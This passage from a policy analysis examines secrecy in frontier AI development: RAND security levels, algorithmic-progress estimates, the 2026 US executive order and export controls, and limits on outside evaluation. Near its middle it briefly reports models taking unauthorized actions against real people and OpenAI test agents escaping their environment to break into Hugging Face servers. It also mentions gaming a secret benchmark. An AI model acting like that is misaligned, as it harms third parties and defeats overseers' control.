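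The study illustrates the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

At level 2 her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3 a member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. It goes through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything. At level 4 two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify her if it leaked.

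At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator who cannot see technical material passes on her request. Two researchers in a separate facility write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches her on a storage device that nobody may carry alone. What was a single message now involves at least four other people. She gets an answer, but she can't look through the recipe and notice something that the people who wrote it missed.

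### Why the top two levels might need government help

At level 5, only people within one country's clearance system, or an equivalent one, would see the most sensitive insights, and companies cannot issue those clearances themselves. The buildings where these people work would have to meet the standard that US intelligence agencies set for their own secure rooms. Building them and getting them approved can take years, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need the top levels to start planning early, even if they never use those levels.

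A company could in principle accept government help in protecting a trade secret without having it classified, for example by keeping it in a building secure enough for intelligence work. But the US government grants clearances to give people access to classified information, so a company that wanted cleared staff would probably need a classified government contract. That contract could also give officials the legal basis to classify the company's methods.

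Daily work would change a great deal at level 4. Staff would report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and the company would review papers and blog posts that touched on sensitive work. Developers could not use AI coding assistants that send data to another company. A leading laboratory could run its own model instead, but a smaller one might have nothing as good. The company would also plant slightly altered training recipes so that it could trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it. Researchers would have to check that they weren't working from an altered version.

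At level 5, no one could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The researchers call this particularly challenging because AI research often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

Some of the experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals, while most of those from the intelligence world thought such measures were essential to protect against a state. Experts who wanted strict security mostly accepted that it would reduce productivity, and those who stressed this loss mostly accepted the need for security. They disagreed about whether a company's methods were valuable enough to justify the loss.

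### How much are better methods worth?

RAND takes its figure of a roughly threefold gain in efficiency a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper covers 2012 to 2023 and mainly measures gains in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then separated the effect of computing power from the effect of better methods:

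capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with computing power, and *b* is the quality of the methods, including better data. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

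e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very uncertain because *k* is estimated from 12 models. Using one Llama generation at a time gives central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. Ho and colleagues got a central estimate of 9 when they followed the models with the best methods, whether or not those models were the most capable.

The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that progress has doubled in speed. The newer one is based on test scores of finished models, so it includes gains from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more figures near the low end. One is a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other is an estimate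 of threefold based on the falling price of using open models.

Companies that are catching up may improve faster than any of these figures suggest. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least computing power any model had needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. A reply to the paper objects that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for poor methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency.

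The annual rates imply a rough value for a head start. At threefold a year, a four-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much computing power, and a ten-month lead to having 2.5 times as much. At sixfold a year, the values are 1.8 and 4.5. By comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI. A head start in methods would be valuable, but on these figures it would matter less than that gap in computing.

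Much of the progress also reaches the whole industry. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Shared methods made training 7.5 times more efficient over roughly a year and a half, a gain of about 3.5 times per year. Differences between companies, which include their secret techniques, accounted for 14 to 18% of the variation in test scores. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90% of performance.

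That last finding may already be out of date. The best model in the data was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was inefficient even by OpenAI's standards. GPT-5, which OpenAI released later in 2025, owed its gains more to better methods than to a bigger training run. It beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it probably took less computing power to train.

Mertens and colleagues found that company secrets made the most difference to small, efficient models. This supports secrecy as a way to prevent misuse more than as a way to stay ahead of China, since terrorists and other small groups are more likely to depend on small models.

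### How long does an unpublished method stay exclusive?

The best recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Buck and Anders report in *How useful is the information you get* that OpenAI had an early version by November 2023 and released the first such model, o1, in September 2024, so it kept the advance to itself for at least ten months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1. OpenAI's lead had lasted about 14 months, including the four months after o1's release showed the public that the idea worked.

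Knowing that something is possible can be enough to lead others to attempt it. In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI writes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Classifying a method would not prevent such attempts if the company kept selling the model.

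Sometimes several laboratories make the same discovery without telling anyone. In 2022, Google DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, which showed that many developers were building models too large for the amount of data they used. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. Classifying DeepMind's results would have kept the discovery from the public, but not from its main competitors.

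Researchers who change jobs take methods with them. Epoch AI gives the example of people who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but notes that researchers also move to the richest laboratories. Leading companies don't seem to stay far ahead of one another. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 points a year, a gap of less than five months of progress.

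Chinese companies have published methods that the United States could not have kept secret. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes three techniques behind DeepSeek's efficiency, including a new form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words to each other. American laboratories can use these techniques. If the United States classified its own methods, it could still learn from China's as long as Chinese companies kept publishing.

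The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives another rough measure. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable because developers cannot train on the questions. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

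None of these figures directly measures how long a secret lasts. Developers with fewer chips would lag even if they knew every method, so the gap in capability can make their methods look worse than they are. Many of them also train on the answers of stronger models, which can have the opposite effect. Even a company that learned a secret on the day a model was released might need three months to train its own model with it.

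Future secrets could last longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little computing power tend to catch up because everyone benefits from better methods, but acknowledges that their progress could slow substantially if leading companies kept more of those methods private. Buck and Anders add that a company whose AI was speeding up its own research might feel so far ahead that it stopped releasing its best models. Competitors would then have less to imitate and might not know there was anything to find.

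On current evidence, a major method gives its discoverer an advantage of several months to a little over a year. Secrets that nobody has revealed may last longer, as in cryptography.

### What secrecy would cost research

No one has measured how much the higher security levels would slow AI research. RAND gives no figure, and Aschenbrenner's 10% was an illustration. If they slowed a laboratory's work by 20%, it would lose 2.4 months of progress every year. If secrecy also kept each method exclusive for four extra months, the slowdown would cancel that gain after 20 months, assuming the rival's own research continued at the same pace. With a 10% slowdown, it would take 40 months. Secrecy therefore looks better for a short, decisive period than as a permanent policy.

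Compartments could also waste computing power, because two teams that cannot talk to each other may run the same failed experiment. AI laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI, and part of an insight's value is knowing what doesn't work.

The loss of foreign staff could be more serious. Level 5 rules out routinely sharing the most sensitive insights with foreign nationals. Many researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad, though some have become citizens. Nobody has published how many the rule would exclude.

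The United States currently attracts Chinese AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If a rule meant to keep methods from reaching China shut these researchers out of the best American projects, some would probably go home with years of experience and whatever methods they remembered.

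Secrecy would also leave fewer people able to check whether AI is safe, although the harm would depend on what was kept secret. Buck and Anders think that no publicly known change in model design since OpenAI's first GPT model is important for understanding whether AI will do what people want, so outsiders could probably do useful safety research without knowing a laboratory's latest design. Outsiders are much worse off without details of how companies train their models to behave and prevent misuse, which Buck and Anders consider the most important thing that insiders know.

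It would be hard to protect one kind of knowledge and publish the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models both more useful and better at doing what people wanted, and so would have been worth stealing before its inventors described it publicly. Keeping it secret might have given one company a long advantage, but it would also have prevented outside researchers from studying its flaws and improving it.

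## What governments restricted in 2026

In 2026 the US government made a test of AI models secret, but it is not publicly known to have classified any company's training methods. That is far less secrecy than Aschenbrenner wanted or the Harris brothers described. The test comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking.

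### The order and its secret test

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days to examine new models. According to The Record, the White House scrapped that draft in May amid internal disagreement, and AI companies had reportedly pressed for 14 days. The final order allows up to 30 days.

Section 3 of the order, in the text that the White House issued, sets up the following process:

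1. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how good AI models are at hacking and related tasks. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
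4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners. The government's access comes with rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organizations get the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

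Steps 3 to 5 are voluntary. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit to develop or release a model.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have a model to themselves. If effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, as RAND estimates, it would grow by a factor of only about 1.25 in 30 days, but by a factor of almost four in six months.

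The order makes the government's yardstick secret and leaves the research alone.

| Part of AI research | Position under the order |
|---|---|
| Training methods | Not classified |
| Model weights | Not classified |
| Details of training runs | Not classified |
| Test results | The government's cyber benchmark is classified, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
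| A model's existence | Not classified, though officials may see a model before the public hears of it |

Companies can still publish their methods or keep them as trade secrets, but those that take part in a safety review may have to reveal more to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says they could face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. It also warns that federal systems holding these details could become a target, so the review could give spies another place to look for companies' secrets.

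### Who checks the test?

There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press) that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to do well or badly on them.

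Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials apply the test fairly. Suppose two companies' models do equally well on every public hacking test, but the NSA designates only one of them as covered. Nobody outside the process could tell whether the other model scored lower on the secret test or officials favored the company that made it.

Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even a model's developers may not learn how officials judged it if they lack clearance. By contrast, the government publishes criteria when it approves drugs or regulates car safety.

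Hickok also cites news reports that, days after the order, the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the news reports are right, the request matters more to outside observers than the classified benchmark does, because they could already read the center's assessments, while the benchmark was new and never public.

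The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

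This would be a good check on technical errors without exposing the benchmark. It would be a weaker check on favoritism, because the assessors would depend on the government for funding and many already work with the agencies they would be checking. The public would gain more from the Federation's other proposal, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

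### The unpublished framework

Agencies met their August 1 deadline for writing the voluntary framework, which sets out how steps 3 to 5 work in practice. On August 3 an unnamed White House official said the framework was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to an Axios report cited in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On August 4, officials discussed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Some smaller companies also came, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. But a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook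 private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room for the briefing on the framework.

The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it defines neither condition clearly. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The government would keep them in high-security facilities, record who used them, and limit employee access.

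If that last rule applies to the developer's own staff, it would restrict a company's use of an unreleased model for its own research, which most oversight proposals miss. A company that could not use its best model for 30 days would lose some of the speed the model gave it.

Open models are exempt from the White House's vetting plan, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Outside observers can therefore still study these models. Some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that have the government's approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review would have had little influence over Chinese companies.

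In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that keeping it secret protects the largest companies while everyone else works without knowing what it says, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On September 10, CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not released it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

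In July the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that they had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. If the framework kept models from the institute, the public would lose a source of test results independent of the US government and the companies.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It asked for the rules, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the program, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

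The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of records and the government's reasons for withholding them.

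| Records | Pages | Reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, which discusses legal authority | 7 | The privacy of internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

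The government said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. It also said the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

Withholding those names is easier to defend than withholding the rules. A list of the banks and utilities with early access would suggest which others had not yet been able to use the model to fix their weaknesses, and attackers could target those first. Seven pages about how a company submits a model are much less likely to help an attacker, unless they describe the secret threshold or the facilities that hold the models, and the government could black out any such passages.

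The national security exemption covers only classified information, so that reason is also hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after someone has asked for it, if a senior official oversees the decision. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons, and by early December there had been no report of the framework's release.

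The list of records shows that officials were using the process. They sent 28 messages about trusted partners in 12 weeks. The list does not include the number of models or partners that the messages concerned.

Some critics, including supporters of testing, want the process to be public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan is one of the sponsors of a bill to have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most government control of AI, fears that the result will be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules.

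Protect Democracy compares what the government discloses with what the companies it reviews disclose. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. Researchers trying to prevent another escape could read both, but could not find out whether the government tests for the same problem in its review.

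The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI was explaining an accident that another company had suffered, and OpenAI chose what to publish. But its explanation is good evidence that detailed information about dangerous AI behavior can be published quickly without revealing how to train the model.

On September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The audits will help outside observers only if the companies or the auditors publish the findings.

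### What NSPM-11 does to protect models

Three days after the executive order, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI for national security. It comes closer to the concerns of Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers than the order does, because it covers the security of data centers and advanced AI.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry on security. They can share information about threats, provide technical support, and carry out joint tests and research with companies. It also directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

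The memorandum offers help to companies, and the measures the Congressional Research Service lists include no order to classify training methods or require security clearances for researchers. The memorandum could be a first step toward the highest security level in RAND's study, but reaching that level would take much more than advice and joint tests.

### The export controls on two Anthropic models

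In the government's most forceful action of 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive on June 12. Within 90 minutes, Anthropic had suspended worldwide access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that the general public could use.

The legal basis was export control, which, unlike classification, can restrict technology the government neither owns nor paid for. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center (2026) described the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans also lost access, probably because Anthropic could not identify its foreign users within an hour and a half.

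The government first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without publishing their names or how it had chosen them. On June 30 it lifted all the controls on both models. The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public waited 19 days for Fable 5.

The directive did not make Anthropic's research secret. The company could still discuss its methods with American colleagues, and it published its own account of the dispute. Outside observers lost access to the models for less than three weeks, after which they could test Fable 5 again. They could not judge whether the danger had justified the suspension, because the government published no evidence of that danger.

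The Cato Institute (2026) says that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence, and that there was no report of an evaluation led by experts. Anthropic says officials had helped test the model beforehand and had assured the company that it was safe. The officials may have learned something new later, such as the reported way around the model's safeguards. A real emergency could justify acting before writing a report, but not publishing nothing once the emergency is over.

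### Was the review still voluntary?

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad release on July 8, and the public got the models the next day, 13 days after the partners.

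*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article also by Conner, argues that OpenAI's choice was voluntary in name only, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It adds that secret rules make abuse easy. In its hypothetical example, officials give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, and nobody outside knows. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

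Critics with very different politics concluded that the order amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto system of involuntary preapproval, and the Cato Institute called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

The order's text rules out mandatory licensing, which is the best argument against the restrictions. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and expects that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But export control gave officials a way to take a model off the market without calling it licensing. An 18-day restriction may also end before a court can rule on its legality. Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with the government to get their models released, which was probably faster than suing.

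Outside observers faced short delays and could test the models once the public had access. A company that expects such delays could instead keep its best model for its own research, where the public would not see it.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Unlike any U.S. action in 2026, the draft covers kinds of technology, not only finished models or a government test.

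China's proposed controls on AI exports have large exceptions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

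Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

| | US order and framework | US directive of June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models above a secret threshold of cyber capability | Two Anthropic models | 23 listed AI technologies |
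| Can outsiders read the rules? | The order, but not the threshold or the framework | No published standard | Yes, in draft |
| Published research | Unaffected | Unaffected | Exempt if already public |
| Can outsiders test the models? | Yes, after public release | Not for 19 days | Yes, online |

Chinese developers can therefore read which technologies their government intends to restrict, while American developers without access to the classified threshold cannot tell exactly where it is set. The comparison favors China a little, because a list of technologies reveals much less to an attacker than a test of hacking abilities would.

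The exemption protects old papers more clearly than new ones. If a Chinese laboratory discovers a better training method that falls on the list, officials could treat its publication as an export that needs a license, because the method is not yet public. The simpler procedure for open-source work might make a license easy to get, but officials could still refuse it. If they did, American companies would lose some of what they now learn from laboratories such as DeepSeek, and outside observers would lose some of the best public descriptions of how frontier models work.

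China has also tried to control what its researchers say abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Papers can still circulate under such advice, but foreign researchers lose the chance to learn in conversations at conferences what the papers leave out.

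## How secrecy would affect outside judgments of AI progress

Despite the restrictions of 2026, outside observers could still get evidence about frontier AI from papers, company disclosures, staff accounts, data centers, tests of released models, and estimates of computing power. Most of this evidence already had large gaps, and classification would widen some of them much more than others.

### What outside observers use now

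Tests of released models are the most direct evidence of AI progress. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Anyone with access to a model can repeat the tests, so outsiders don't have to rely on a company's claims. The conclusions still depend on which tests are used. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration, it found one in other measures but not in a coding measure that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

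Papers help explain where the progress comes from. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the recipes and datasets others published in each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, about 1/400,000 of what DeepSeek's R1 took, so the split between data and design may be different at the frontier. They could do the study only because the recipes and data were public.

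Outsiders usually estimate the computing power behind a model by multiplying several guesses:

training compute = chips × calculations per second × share of capacity used × seconds of training

Suppose a journalist learns that a company has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and guesses that it trained a model on them for 90 days at 40% of capacity. The journalist would estimate that training took about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the company trained the model for only 30 of those days and spent the other 60 on experiments, the true figure would be a third of that.

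Companies also publish figures about themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, used Anthropic's figure and standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers at the company could do, as summarized in METR's *Notes*. Outsiders can check Kwa's reasoning, but they can't check Anthropic's figure.

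Staff describe their work in interviews, online posts and private conversations, and some of what they say reaches the public as rumor. Data centers are too large to hide, but their size shows only how much computing a company could do, not how the company uses that capacity. METR has also looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. This method works without access to the model, as long as people publish the discoveries made with it.

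### The hidden frontier

A company's best model is usually unreleased. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) described how every major model spends months inside its company before the public can use it. Its example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that OpenAI did not plan to release for months. Delaney and Acharya expected the gap to grow as companies kept more of their best models for their own research, and they described policymakers as "flying blind". They also want much tighter security against theft, so their complaint about missing information is not an objection to all secrecy.

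By late 2026 there was better evidence of how much outsiders were missing. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Including the internal models made that conclusion untenable and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

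Some well-informed people had guessed much lower. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Anthropic had already put the figure at 1.5 or more in a document published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, so a careful reader of company documents could have come closer.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks the public scores were enough to show that Anthropic had sped up in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic was going through the same change that OpenAI had a year earlier, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, and AI's help with research may have had little to do with it. This is a serious objection to METR's explanation. The public scores can't settle why Anthropic sped up, and the internal evidence that might settle it is mostly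 secret.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

An error of this kind leads to others. If outsiders know from tests roughly how capable a model is, but think it took three times as much computing power as it did, they will conclude that the company's methods are a third as efficient as they are. They will then expect progress to slow sharply when chips run short, and will expect too much from export controls on chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so chips remain important despite the correction. Outsiders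 could not have made the correction themselves, and they cannot check it now.

### One disclosure: OpenAI's pretraining record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released figures that AI companies normally keep to themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

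loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, its average loss is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token had therefore been growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by about 17% (*e*^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

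Without the record of the loss, outsiders would have had little idea that it had broken its trend. Test scores come from finished models, so they mix the effects of pretraining with those of the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indexes did not break their trend when the loss did. METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that differences in how well models use long answers could explain the mismatch.

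The record also changes our understanding of earlier progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from other sources, chiefly reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pretraining was improving again from early 2026. This matters to forecasters because a company with two working ways to improve its models is less likely to stall than one with a single way.

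Outsiders would still have had some evidence of the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that it fits what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, much of the sudden improvement came from OpenAI catching up after a bad spell, and could not continue for long at the same rate. Nine months of figures are too few to tell whether this is so. But before the record came out, outsiders had only Brockman's description and no measure of how large the improvement was.

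The record has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the code, has not released it, and admits that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praises the disclosure but would like the same chart plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that, readers cannot tell how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from training on more chips.

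Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress. Someone who saw only the losses would have seen almost no progress between the two models.

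### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can fill some of these gaps if they know what they are allowed to say. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

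The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. People whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still break a rule about what to send and how, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose views are inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened without seeing the messages and the policies. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything, leaving evaluators with less information.

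The researchers lost their jobs for breaking, or allegedly breaking, a company's rules, but they could still dispute the decision in public. If the same information had been classified, they might have faced a criminal investigation, and defending themselves could have disclosed more secrets.

### What a lag hides

A delay between when a company has an AI system and when the public can test it sometimes distorts the apparent pace of progress. Two calculations illustrate when this happens. All their assumptions except the starting rates are invented, and neither is a forecast.

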